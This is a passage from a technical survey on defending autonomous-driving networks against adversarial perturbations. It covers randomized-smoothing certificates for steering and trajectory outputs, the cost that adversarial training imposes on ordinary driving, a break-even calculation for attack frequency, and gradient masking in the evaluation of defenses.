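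Like training on small pixel changes, the certificate covers per-frame and universal noise but not patches or blur. Changing a 10-by-10-pixel patch from black to white already produces a perturbation with a norm of 17. The certificate also applies to each frame separately, so an attacker can push the steering command 4 degrees in the same direction on every frame.

### The median

Chiang and colleagues proposed the median because a few extreme outputs can pull the mean a long way. Their bound follows from the bound on the mean. Pick a steering angle y and ask what fraction of the noisy copies give a command of y or less. This fraction is the mean of a function that is 1 or 0, so the earlier argument limits how far an attacker can change it. If the fraction is Φ(r/σ) on the clean image, it is at least one half on the attacked image, and so the attacked median is at most y. Repeating the argument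 in the other direction gives

$$h_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; \mathrm{median}\big[f(x+\delta+G)\big] \;\le\; h_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

where h with subscript q is the command that a fraction q of the noisy copies do not exceed.

In the steering example, Φ(−0.2) = 0.42 and Φ(0.2) = 0.58, so the median under attack must lie between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the commands on the clean image. If these commands are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one degree, the median can move by at most 0.2 degrees, a twentieth of the limit for the mean. The bound doesn't require a fixed output range because it depends on how widely the commands spread around the median.

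The median works less well when the policy's outputs on the noisy copies disagree. Suppose an obstacle lies ahead, and the policy steers 10 degrees left on half of the copies and 10 degrees right on the other half. The mean is straight ahead, into the obstacle. The median is a turn to one side, which is better, but a tiny perturbation can switch it to the other side, and its certificate is 20 degrees wide. A certificate this wide can be a useful warning.

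A real system must estimate the percentiles from a limited number of copies. Chiang and colleagues sort the outputs and use the binomial distribution to pick two that enclose the true percentiles with a chosen confidence. With 100 copies and 95% confidence at each end, the method picks the 34th and 67th commands in the sorted list instead of the 42nd and 58th. For commands with a standard deviation of one degree, this raises the typical limit from 0.2 to about 0.4 degrees. With 1,000 copies, the limit is about 0.27 degrees.

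Both bounds hold simultaneously with at least 90% confidence. At 10 frames a second, that allows up to one wrong certificate per second on average, so a developer would want much higher confidence, which requires more noisy copies.

The bound still holds if the car receives an attacked image, because the clean image lies within r of it. The percentiles computed on the attacked image therefore enclose the median command for the clean image.

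### Network passes per second

With 100 noisy copies per frame at 10 frames a second, the steering network runs 1,000 times a second instead of 10. This is feasible for DAVE-2, which has about 27 million connections and would need roughly 27 billion multiplications a second. A graphics card can process the copies in parallel, so the delay per frame need not grow a hundredfold. But if one pass through a large planner took 0.1 seconds and filled the card's memory, the 100 copies would have to run one after another and would take 10 seconds.

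Certificates for larger perturbations need far more copies. For a change of one grey level in every input value, with σ = 0.25, the bound uses the 0.09th and 99.91st percentiles. It takes about 3,300 copies, or 33,000 passes a second, to be 95% confident that the largest sampled command is at or above the upper percentile. If the commands stay normally distributed that far out, the limit is 3.1 degrees. For 8 grey levels, no practical number of copies would be enough to estimate the percentiles.

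An operator can drive with 100 noisy copies of each image and compute certificates afterwards on recorded images. This gives evidence about the policy in general but no warning while the car is moving.

The certificate also depends on the network giving consistent commands on noisy images. Chiang and colleagues put a denoiser in front of the network, which avoids retraining. Another option is to train the network on noisy images with the original steering labels. Noise training alone gives little protection against an attacker, as the linear example showed, but here the averaging provides the protection and the training only makes the commands consistent.

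### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user choose how often the output must be acceptable. The user sets a tolerance, such as 2 degrees either side of the network's command, and a probability P. If a fraction p_A of the noisy copies fall within the tolerance on the clean image, a single noisy copy of the attacked image falls within it with probability at least P as long as the perturbation's l2 norm is at most

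$$\epsilon_x = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(P)\big)$$

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.95 and P = 0.8, the radius is 0.25 × (1.64 − 0.84) = 0.20. This is four times the radius in the earlier example, but at 10 frames a second it still allows two commands per second outside the tolerance. With P = 0.99 the formula gives a negative radius, so there is no certificate.

For a network with bounded outputs, Rekavandi and colleagues prove a robustness guarantee for the mean output over many noisy copies of the input. Averaging should enlarge the certified radius, but on a synthetic test function their radii were only slightly larger than those for a single noisy copy. One extreme output can still pull the mean outside the tolerance. Their guarantee for a limited number of copies requires the user to widen the tolerance beforehand, which they call a discount.

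*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) replaces the mean of the outputs with a trimmed mean. The method, α-smoothing, sorts the outputs, discards a fraction α at each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 it is the mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

In the proof, each copy's output falls outside the tolerance with probability 1 − q, independently of the others. If at most αn of the n outputs fall outside, trimming removes them all, even when they are all on the same side, so the average of the rest is within the tolerance. With 50 copies and q = 0.9, the trimmed mean is within the tolerance with probability at least 0.94 for α = 0.15 and 0.99 for α = 0.2.

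In the earlier steering example, σ = 0.25 and 95% of the network's copies are within 2 degrees. With 50 copies and α = 0.2, the trimmed mean is within 2 degrees with 99% probability for every perturbation up to 0.25 × (1.64 − 1.28) = 0.09 in l2 norm, whereas a single copy has no certificate at that probability.

The paper also converts the radius to other norms. For an l-infinity budget, it divides the radius by the square root of the number of input values, which is 199 for this image. The radius of 0.09 then becomes 0.12 grey levels, about a seventieth of the shuttle's budget.

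The experiments located a camera from its photographs in three outdoor scenes in Cambridge, a task related to finding a car's position on a map. α-smoothing had a lower certified median error than the unsmoothed model at every perturbation size. Some images received no certificate, and the examples shown have bad lighting or an obstructed view. The tolerance in two scenes was 5 meters, wider than a traffic lane. The smoothing used only 10 copies per image and estimated p_A with only 75% confidence.

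### Using the variance and the gradient

These methods count only whether each output is inside or outside the tolerance. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, a paper at the ICML conference in July 2026, use more of what the noisy copies show. They measure the variance C of the outputs and the norm of the gradient G of the smoothed function, then work out the worst network consistent with both. The mean can move by at most

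$$\Delta(r) = r\|G\| + \sqrt{C - \sigma^2\|G\|^2}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - r^2/\sigma^2}$$

The left term is the linear change in the output near the image. The right term covers any other change, and it grows exponentially once r exceeds σ. The bound that doesn't use the gradient is √(C(e^(r²/σ²) − 1)).

The table applies these bounds to the steering example, with σ = 0.25 and a standard deviation of one degree in the commands across the noisy copies. The gradient row assumes that half of the variance comes from the linear trend. All rows assume exact percentiles, variances and gradients, so bounds estimated from real samples would be wider.

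| Bound | Largest movement at r = 0.05 | Largest movement at r = 0.78 (one grey level everywhere) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, from the output range only | 4.0° | 25° |
| Mean, with the variance | 0.20° | No limit below 25° |
| Mean, with the variance and gradient | 0.16° | No limit below 25° |
| Median, normally distributed commands | 0.20° | 3.1° |

Using the variance in the bound accounts for most of the improvement at the small radius. At the large radius, only the median gives a useful bound, and that bound depends on the commands following a normal distribution far into its tails, whereas the variance-based bounds hold for any distribution.

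Zhang and Frank add the known output range to the bound in their main experiments. For a network that predicts how far an image of a handwritten digit has been rotated, the mean certified radius at a tolerance of 10 degrees was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for α-smoothing. The images have 784 pixels, so a radius of 0.21 equals a change of about 1.9 grey levels to every pixel. On a 66 by 200 color image, the same radius would equal a change of about 0.27 grey levels.

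The second task was estimating ages from 64 by 64 pixel face photographs, with a tolerance of six years. The mean radius was 2.15, or about 5 grey levels on every value, which is close to the size of attack that the shuttle operator worries about. α-smoothing had a mean radius of 0.82 and certified nothing on 59 of the 100 photographs. But the noise had a standard deviation of 191 grey levels, and the certificate covers only the estimate's stability. A network that gives everyone the same age would have an unlimited radius, so an operator should consider a large certificate alongside the smoothed network's clean error.

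Certified radii are also usually smaller than the perturbations attackers need in practice. On the digits, at one noise level, PGD needed perturbations 3.4 times as large as the certified radius on average to move the output beyond the tolerance. For two of the 100 digits, it succeeded with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius. Some failures like these are expected, because the variance and gradient are estimated from random samples with 95% confidence. That confidence level is approximate, and Zhang and Frank consider it accurate from about 10,000 noisy copies, which would mean 100,000 passes a second at 10 frames a second.

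None of these four regression papers tests its method on steering data. Chiang and colleagues certify object detectors on a standard photograph collection, and both Rekavandi papers test on synthetic functions and a camera location task. Zhang and Frank mention steering angles only as an example of an output with a fixed range. The degrees in the table therefore come from assumed spreads, and an operator would first have to measure the real spread of a steering network's commands under noise.

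### From a certified prediction to a stable car

A limit on a network's prediction does not by itself show that the car stays on the road. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) connects the prediction limit to the car's safety for one part of the driving task. Its network estimates from a camera image how well the tires grip the road, measured as cornering stiffness, and a separate controller uses the estimate to set the steering and the highest safe speed.

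Median smoothing turns the stiffness estimate into an interval. An L1 adaptive controller receives this interval and keeps the car stable and near the lane center as long as the interval contains the true stiffness, whatever the attacker did to the image. A larger perturbation budget only widens the interval, which makes the car drive more slowly and eventually stop.

The guarantee assumes that the smoothed estimate on a clean image is within a known distance β of the true stiffness, which smoothing cannot ensure. The theorem also computes its interval from the clean image, which a car under attack does not have. Using the percentiles from the received image and widening the interval by β at both ends would fix this, but the wider interval would make the car drive more slowly.

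The tests used simulated images from CARLA and two sets of real road images. PGD attacks on the ordinary estimator made the simulated car unstable on all three, with a score of 200 on a measure where 0 is stable. With smoothing, the score was 0 on all three, and the car was about 1% slower than the ordinary system without an attack. The paper gives the attack size as 255 without a norm or unit, so it is hard to tell how strong the attack was. Even without an attack, this system's speed was only 16.8 on the CARLA images, compared with 29.4 for a version that classifies the weather and looks up the stiffness.

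The weather version also defines a set of safe mistakes for each label, an idea that could carry over to planners. Mistaking rain for snow only makes the car cautious, while mistaking snow for sunshine is dangerous, so the certificate has to rule out only the dangerous mistakes. Smoothing did not restore full stability in these tests, but it reduced the instability score from 200 to 6.4 on the CARLA images and from 37.5 to 19 on one of the real sets.

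No steering direction is always safe, but slowing down reduces the effect of a steering error. Over three seconds, the distance a car drifts sideways under a constant steering error grows with the square of its speed. With the 4-degree bound at the front wheels, the shuttle would stay within a meter of the lane center over that time at speeds up to about 2.9 m/s. It could slow down whenever the certified bound widens, although an attacker could exploit this to make it drive very slowly.

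### Smoothing predicted paths

The nearest study with a trajectory output concerns the paths of other road users. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) smooths two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, that forecast a vehicle's path from its recent positions. The attacker is the other driver, who deviates slightly from normal driving to make the model predict the wrong path. The study uses PGD to compute the changes in steering and acceleration, with a limit of 0.25 to 1 meter on how far the altered path can stray from the original.

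The study compares two kinds of noise. Position noise shifts each recorded position separately, which is simple but produces movements no car could make. If positions arrive every 0.2 seconds, noise of 0.25 meters on each one changes the apparent speed by about 1.8 m/s from step to step. Control noise changes the recorded steering and acceleration and recomputes the path, so the noisy copies still look drivable. The final forecast is the mean over 20 noisy copies.

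The table gives the average distance in meters between the predicted and true paths. L-GAP contains left turns from a driving simulator, and rounD contains recordings of German roundabouts. All noise is at the lowest level, 0.25 meters.

| Model and data | Smoothing | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| | Position noise | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
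| | Control noise, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | Control noise | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| | Position noise | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| | Control noise | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

ADAPT improved in every column. Trajectron++ gained the most on rounD, where its error under the smallest attack fell by 72%, but its error without an attack nearly tripled. That increase contradicts the abstract's claim that smoothing does not compromise accuracy in ordinary conditions, though the other three cases fit it. An increase from 12 to 34 centimeters may still be acceptable, because the error under attack was about 5 meters.

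The type of noise matters as much as the decision to smooth. Position noise raised ADAPT's error without an attack on rounD from 0.54 to 1.50 meters. The highest level of control noise raised Trajectron++'s error under attack from 4.99 to 10.60 meters, worse than no defense. A developer would have to test both types on each model, starting at low noise levels.

These are measured errors, and Schumann and colleagues leave certificates to future work. They also do not say whether the attacker computed the changes against the smoothed model or the original. If it was the original, the test may overstate the gain, as with AutoJoin.

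Certificates might work better here than on camera images because the input is much smaller. Twelve past positions are 24 coordinates, so shifting each coordinate by 0.25 meters gives an l2 norm of 1.2 meters. With noise of 1 meter, the median bound would use the 11th and 89th percentiles, and 100 noisy copies of the input are enough to estimate them. However, this much noise already spoiled several of the forecasts.

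None of these studies certifies the car's own planned path. A path of six points has 12 coordinates, and median smoothing would give each one a separate lower and upper limit. For all 24 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each would need a confidence of about 99.8%. The median path might also combine points from different maneuvers, such as passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

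Planners that choose among candidate paths could run on many noisy copies of the image and take the most common choice. The standard certificate for such a vote has radius σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the top two candidates. With thousands of similar candidates, the vote would split, and shares of 30% and 20% with σ = 0.25 give a radius of only 0.04. Grouping the candidates by maneuver would increase the radius. If 95% of the copies led to some path that stays in the lane, the radius for staying in the lane would be 0.41, or about half a grey level on every value of a 66 by 200 image. The certificate would cover only the maneuver, not the exact path.

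### Reinforcement learning policies

Smoothing also applies to agents like the one that reads a table of nearby vehicles. CROP, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, smooths the estimated value Q of each action over noisy observations. It certifies the chosen action if no permitted perturbation can raise another action's smoothed value above the chosen action's. It also certifies a lower bound on the total reward of a run, which is closer to what a driver cares about.

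The action certificate uses the mean bound, so it depends on the range of possible values. Suppose values run from 0 to 100, and the smoothed value is 60 for braking and 55 for holding speed. With noise of 1 meter on every distance, the certified radius is 0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.60) − Φ⁻¹(0.55)), or about 6 centimeters. False readings larger than that might change the action.

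## Measuring what a defense costs in ordinary driving

A car is almost never under attack, so a defense that makes ordinary driving slightly worse can do more harm than it prevents. Both adversarial training and smoothing have this problem. Smoothing nearly tripled the clean error of one model that Schumann and colleagues tested. Most studies report the decline as a rise in average error on recorded data, which is a poor guide to how well a car drives.

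### Why a small rise in average error can hide a large loss

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering models, measured their errors on recordings, and then let them drive in CARLA. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had the same mean squared error, 0.0066, in an unfamiliar town, but one completed 4% of its trips there and the other 56%.

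One cause is the shortage of off-center views in recordings of good driving. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two side cameras to the test data, the correlation rose to 0.77. Changing the error measure helped less. The correlation reached 0.61 with absolute error, and weighting that error by speed or summing it over consecutive frames brought no further improvement.

An average also mixes easy frames with hard ones. The same team used real recordings to compare models that choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. The best and worst models differed by 5.3 percentage points in overall accuracy, but the gap was only 0.4 points on straight driving and 18.3 points in turns (50.7% against 32.4%).

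The L2 error of planners is no better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared L2 error with the closed-loop driving scores of seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.36, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43). UniAD had the lowest L2 error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, one reason for the mismatch is that L2 error penalizes a safe path that differs from the human driver's.

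### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) sorts the errors of learned controllers into three kinds, using a threshold η for the loss. A transient error is a loss above η on a single input when the loss on all nearby inputs stays below η, such as swerving on one frame but steering correctly just before and after it. A systematic error is a loss above η on every input, such as a constant pull to the right. A conditional error is an average loss above η on one part of the data and below η on the rest, such as steering too little on sharp bends.

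All three can produce the same average. Suppose the shuttle drives at 8 m/s for 100 seconds, its network sends ten commands a second, and the mean absolute error is 0.1 degrees at the front wheels. The table assumes a 2.7-meter wheelbase.

| Error | How the average of 0.1° arises | Mean squared error (square degrees) | Sideways drift after 2 seconds, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 0.1° on every frame | 0.01 | 0.08 m |
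| Transient | 10° on ten isolated frames | 1.0 | 0.8 m |
| Conditional | 5° on 20 consecutive frames in one bend | 0.5 | 4.1 m |

Only the conditional error is sure to take the shuttle out of its lane. After a transient error, the network's next commands are sound and would normally steer the shuttle back. Mean squared error is highest for the transient error, so neither average identifies the dangerous network.

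### A theorem about where the errors go

Lechner and colleagues also generalized adversarial training to what they call safety-domain training. A safety domain D is a set of inputs that all require the same kind of output z. For example, D could contain every lidar scan with an object right in front of a robot, and z could be any command except driving forward. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{\tilde{x}\in D_i} L\big(z_i, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)$$

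where λ sets the weight of the worst cases. Adversarial training is the special case in which each domain is the set of inputs within ε of one training image and the ordinary loss term is absent.

The theorem states that the expected loss is at least as large outside the domains as inside them. Training continues until the loss is at most δ everywhere in the domains, so the average inside is at most δ. The average outside is at least δ because the team assumes that the total training loss cannot fall below δ and that the loss on new data is at least as large as the training loss. The team also assumes that the domains are bounded and never contradict the training labels.

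The claim that the extra errors gather near the edges of the domains also assumes that a network's loss on an input does not depend on inputs far away, and that retraining the network leaves its loss on each input about the same. A car trained never to accelerate with an obstacle less than 10 meters ahead would then make the extra errors at slightly larger distances. For example, it might fail to start moving when the nearest vehicle is 12 meters away.

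The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because its conclusion follows mostly from the assumption that δ is both the upper bound on error inside the domains and the lower bound outside them. The theorem also doesn't compare the network with an ordinarily trained one, so it cannot show that ordinary driving gets worse. In adversarial training, the domains are small neighborhoods of the training images, and almost every new camera image lies outside them. The theorem then implies only that error on new images is at least as high as on training images, which is usually true anyway.

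### The carrier robot

The experiments are better evidence. Lechner and colleagues built a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one meter. One network recognizes the gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another turns lidar scans into one of seven movement commands. They trained the gesture network on FGSM images with budgets of 1 and 2 grey levels, and the lidar network with increasingly strict safety domains. Level 1 forbids driving forward when three neighboring lidar rays measure less than 20 centimeters, and levels 2 and 3 forbid it when a single ray does. Level 3 also covers scans with longer readings on the other rays.

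| Network | Training | Accuracy on clean validation data | Result in seven real scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | 1 grey level | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | 2 grey levels | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Lidar | Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 completed |
| Lidar | Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 completed |
| Lidar | Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 completed |
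| Lidar | Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 completed |

The gesture network lost 5.6 points of accuracy without visible harm, but the lidar network lost 7.9 points and failed two scenarios as a result. The lidar failures at levels 1 and 2 occurred only while the robot was moving forward, close to the edge of the safety domains, as the theory predicted. The gesture errors were spread across the scenarios, and the team interprets them as transient.

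An attacker could make the ordinary lidar network drive forward with a large object 10 centimeters ahead, but provably could not do this to the networks trained at levels 1 to 3. The seven scenarios contained no attacks, so they measured only how much the protection worsened ordinary driving.

The gesture result probably overstates how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy in general. The team retrained only the last few layers, so most of the network could not adapt to the perturbations. The network lost ordinary accuracy without becoming robust. With perturbations of 2 grey levels, its accuracy on attacked training images was 32.5%, about the same as random guessing among three gestures.

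### Newer training methods in simulated driving

The follow-up study, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested whether newer methods lose less accuracy. It includes the most direct evidence on driving. A network learned from a human driver on a test track to predict the road's curvature from a camera image of 160 by 48 pixels. It then drove in VISTA, a simulator built on recorded data.

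The baseline was a convolutional network with 440,000 parameters. The team compared it with several changes that earlier work had linked to robustness:

- a larger convolutional network with 7.7 million parameters
- a vision transformer with 2 million parameters, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate
- a smoother activation function (SiLU)
- a stronger penalty on large weights
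- adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training

Each version was trained with perturbation budgets from 0 to 8 grey levels, using a multi-step form of FGSM. Each trained network drove 400 times, half in summer and winter conditions like those in training and half in autumn or at night. A crash was defined as leaving the road.

Most of the ordinarily trained networks finished all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. At the larger training budgets, no network drove safely, although the large network and the vision transformer crashed less than the baseline. The stronger weight penalty helped only at small budgets, and SiLU made driving worse. Adversarial training was especially harmful in autumn, a condition missing from the training data. The ordinarily trained networks drove best over all four conditions.

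The abstract concludes that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude". The introduction makes the narrower claim that the loss is about ten times the improvement from the newer methods. The paper's tables contradict the broader claim. On the gesture task, adversarial training at 4 grey levels lowered one network's clean test accuracy from 93.5% to 68.6% but raised its accuracy under attack from 2.3% to 77.0%, a gain three times the loss.

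The best combination, a vision transformer with 304 million parameters trained with adversarial weight perturbation at 8 grey levels, reached 88.9% accuracy on clean test images and 89.7% under attack on a separate validation set. The most accurate ordinary network reached 94.1% on clean images but only 0.8% under attack. Even the narrower claim looks exaggerated for the lidar task. Widening the network at safety level 2 added about 2 points of accuracy, but the wider network still lost nearly 7 points to the safety training.

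The driving experiment remains the strongest argument against adversarial training for steering, but the paper describes no attacks during the simulated drives. The experiment therefore measured the crashes that the defense caused, but not whether it would prevent any during an attack. The paper gives the crash counts only in a plot.

### Evidence since 2024

No later study appears to have repeated the driving experiment with attacks included. Results from related tasks suggest that how much a defense worsens ordinary driving depends heavily on the training method.

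On robot arms, *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that retraining OpenVLA's visual encoder raised the failure rate without an attack by only 1.6% on average. Failures under two patch attacks that the encoder had not trained on fell by 19.1% and 36.0%. The effect without an attack varied by task group, with the failure rate rising from 12.0% to 17.3% in one group and falling from 26.9% to 22.8% in another.

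*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that recognize a location from a photograph. On one of two networks, plain adversarial training lost 9.5 points of clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) in the first three epochs, while the paper's method, ARAFT, lost 2.2. ARAFT eventually reached 47.3% accuracy under attack while losing 4.6 points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training exceeded that accuracy under attack only by losing 14.3 points of clean accuracy.

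Tai (2026) is more pessimistic in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*. According to this preprint, adversarial fine-tuning of robot policies usually lowers clean accuracy by 5% to 15% and recovers 10% to 50% of the robustness lost to attacks. Tai also proves an upper limit on the sum of a policy's capability and its robustness, both measured as information in nats, but the limit is too loose to force a trade-off. For OpenVLA, the correct actions contain about 26 nats of information and the policy's own actions can carry at most 38.8, so the sum for a perfect and perfectly robust policy would be at most about 65 nats, below the paper's tightest limits of 86 to 142.

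Training on natural disturbances can improve ordinary driving, as it did for AutoJoin. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), fine-tuning on perturbed images reduced the average distance from the intended path in normal conditions from 1.18 to 1.02. The fine-tuned model also finished every run with mud, raindrops, strong sun or a wet road, while the original failed most of them. These disturbances were not adversarial, so the result does not contradict the VISTA experiment.

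### A measuring procedure

A fair comparison requires the ordinary and defended policies to have the same data, design, number of training steps and random seeds. If the defense fine-tunes an existing model for three epochs, the ordinary model should get three more epochs on clean images. One training run of each is too few. In *MOVER* (2026), the same method trained with two seeds had driving scores of 89.52 and 87.41 on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. That difference is more than twice the 0.95 points that MA2T recovered for UniAD.

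The ordinary policy also has to be run in the same test as the defended one, because scores copied from another paper may contain errors or come from different simulator settings. For example, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* lists the same two scores that Zhang and colleagues report for UniAD and VAD without an attack, but it gives each planner the other's score and credits a different paper. One of the two tables probably has the scores swapped.

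Both policies then drive in closed loop without an attack, on the same routes with the same weather and traffic. Fixing the simulator's seed is necessary but does not guarantee repeatable results. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that five CARLA runs with the same seed produced driving scores of either 53.7 or 32.2, because the physics engine diverged after a collision. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) found differences of more than one point between identical agents. The public CARLA leaderboard repeats its routes five times with different seeds for this reason, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023).

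Crashes are rare, so estimating a crash rate takes many runs. A policy that finishes 200 runs without a crash could still have a true crash rate of 1.5%. If a defense doubles the crash rate from 2% to 4%, a developer needs about 1,100 runs of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Even a difference that looks large can be due to chance. In *MOVER*, one planner had 29 collisions and another 18 in about 15,000 open-loop checks, and a test gave p = 0.14.

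The test software can also hide a defense's harm to ordinary driving. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaces the model's steering with an angle toward the next point on the route. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) switched this off on a set of ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed. A rule that uses no sensors and drives toward the route points at 5 m/s scored 48.57 with the default controller. If a defense made UniAD's steering worse, the default controller could hide much of the damage.

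Several results should accompany the mean error:

- collisions and departures from the lane
- human interventions
- routes completed, time taken and needless stops
- each of these separately for bends, junctions, darkness and bad weather, to expose conditional errors

Time matters because a defense can avoid crashes by driving slowly, as IGCARL did to a small degree. The driving agent in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) succeeded in every attack-free episode but drove less efficiently than ordinary PPO. Bench2Drive's comfort score would reward such caution. Across eight models, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that this score had a 0.97 correlation with the time a car spent standing still. When they scored comfort per meter driven instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

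The last step is to repeat this for several training budgets. The shuttle operator could train at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and test every network both without an attack and under the same 8-level attack. Plotting one failure rate against the other gives a trade-off curve. Each saved checkpoint adds a point, and the operator can pick the most robust policy whose clean loss is acceptable. Small budgets are worth including because *RobustVLA* (2025) found that small training perturbations gave a robot policy strong robustness to larger noise.

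MA2T varies the training budgets, but its table lists only the error under attack. Readers can identify the most robust setting from it, but not how much each setting worsens clean driving.

### The break-even calculation

Whether a point on the curve is worth choosing depends on how often attacks occur. Let p be the share of driving under attack, C the rise in error without an attack, and G the fall in error under attack. The defense adds C during a share 1 − p of the driving and saves G during the rest, so it pays when

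$$pG > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

MA2T raised UniAD's clean L2 error by 0.20 m and lowered its error under PGD with an l-infinity budget by 0.71 m. The break-even share, the fraction of driving that must be under attack for the two changes to cancel out, is therefore 0.20/(0.20 + 0.71) = 0.22. For VAD under AutoAttack, clean error rose by 0.35 m and error under attack fell by 0.11 m, so the share is 0.76. The table gives the break-even share for other white-box attacks in the same paper.

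| Attack | UniAD: gain G | UniAD: break-even share | VAD: gain G | VAD: break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l1 | 0.01 m | 0.95 | 0.02 m | 0.95 |
| PGD, l2 | 0.10 m | 0.67 | 0.06 m | 0.85 |
| PGD, l-infinity | 0.71 m | 0.22 | 0.04 m | 0.90 |
| AutoAttack | 0.77 m | 0.21 | 0.11 m | 0.76 |

Even in the best case, UniAD would have to be under attack for 12 minutes of every hour before MA2T lowered its average error. Of these attacks, AutoAttack gives VAD its lowest break-even share. ARAFT's result on place recognition gives a much lower share of 4.6/(4.6 + 47.3) = 0.09, because the original network had no accuracy left under attack.

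Doing the calculation in crashes can give a very different result, because L2 error does not measure harm. Suppose a defense raises the shuttle's ordinary crash rate from one to two per 100,000 hours, and lowers the chance of a crash in an hour under attack from 90% to 30%. C is then 0.00001 and G is 0.6, so the defense reduces crashes overall if more than about one hour in 60,000 is under attack. An operator would need the closed-loop crash counts from the measuring procedure to do this calculation with real numbers.

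Attack frequency also depends on attackers' choices. An attacker can wait for a bend at dusk, where a steering error does the most damage, or disturb a whole fleet at once with one universal perturbation. A visible defense may also discourage attackers, so p can be lower with the defense than without it. If MA2T deterred every attack on UniAD, it would prevent the full 1.35 m that PGD adds to the original planner's error. Even then, the break-even share would fall only to 0.20/1.35 = 0.15, so deterrence alone would not justify MA2T on L2 error.

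## Testing whether the robustness is real

The gain G in the break-even calculation is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, since an attack that fails for technical reasons makes any policy look robust. This has happened often with defenses for image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by making the attacker's gradients useless. Using perturbations within the budgets these defenses claimed to withstand, they broke six completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more, although nearly all of these had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

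Adversarial training has a better record. The two ICLR defenses that did not depend on useless gradients both used it, and one kept 47% accuracy on small images under the new attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it among the few defenses that survive adaptive attacks, though it scales poorly to large models. MA2T and IGCARL probably provide some real robustness, so the tests need to measure how much.

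### Gradient masking

A defense masks its gradients when gradient-based attacks fail but harmful perturbations still exist. For example, suppose a car rounds every measured gap to the nearest 5 meters and sets its acceleration to 0.5 × (rounded gap − 20). The true gap is 22 meters, and the attacker can change the reading by one meter. Every reading between 17.5 and 22.5 rounds to 20, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. The car looks robust, but a reading of 23 rounds to 25 and makes it accelerate at 2.5 m/s² toward the vehicle ahead.

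Athalye and colleagues get around this by computing the output normally but computing the gradient as if rounding left the number unchanged. The gradient is then 0.5, and PGD moves the reading to 23. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

Randomness and long chains of computation can also mask gradients. If a defense adds random noise, the gradient from a single run may point in the wrong direction, so the attacker averages gradients over many runs. In a long chain, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during adversarial training if the training attack is weak, because misleading gradients then reduce the loss as effectively as robustness does.

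The 2018 paper lists five signs of masking. Each also has other possible causes in driving tests.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more harm than a many-step attack | More steps should find worse perturbations | The attack maximizes something other than the reported error |
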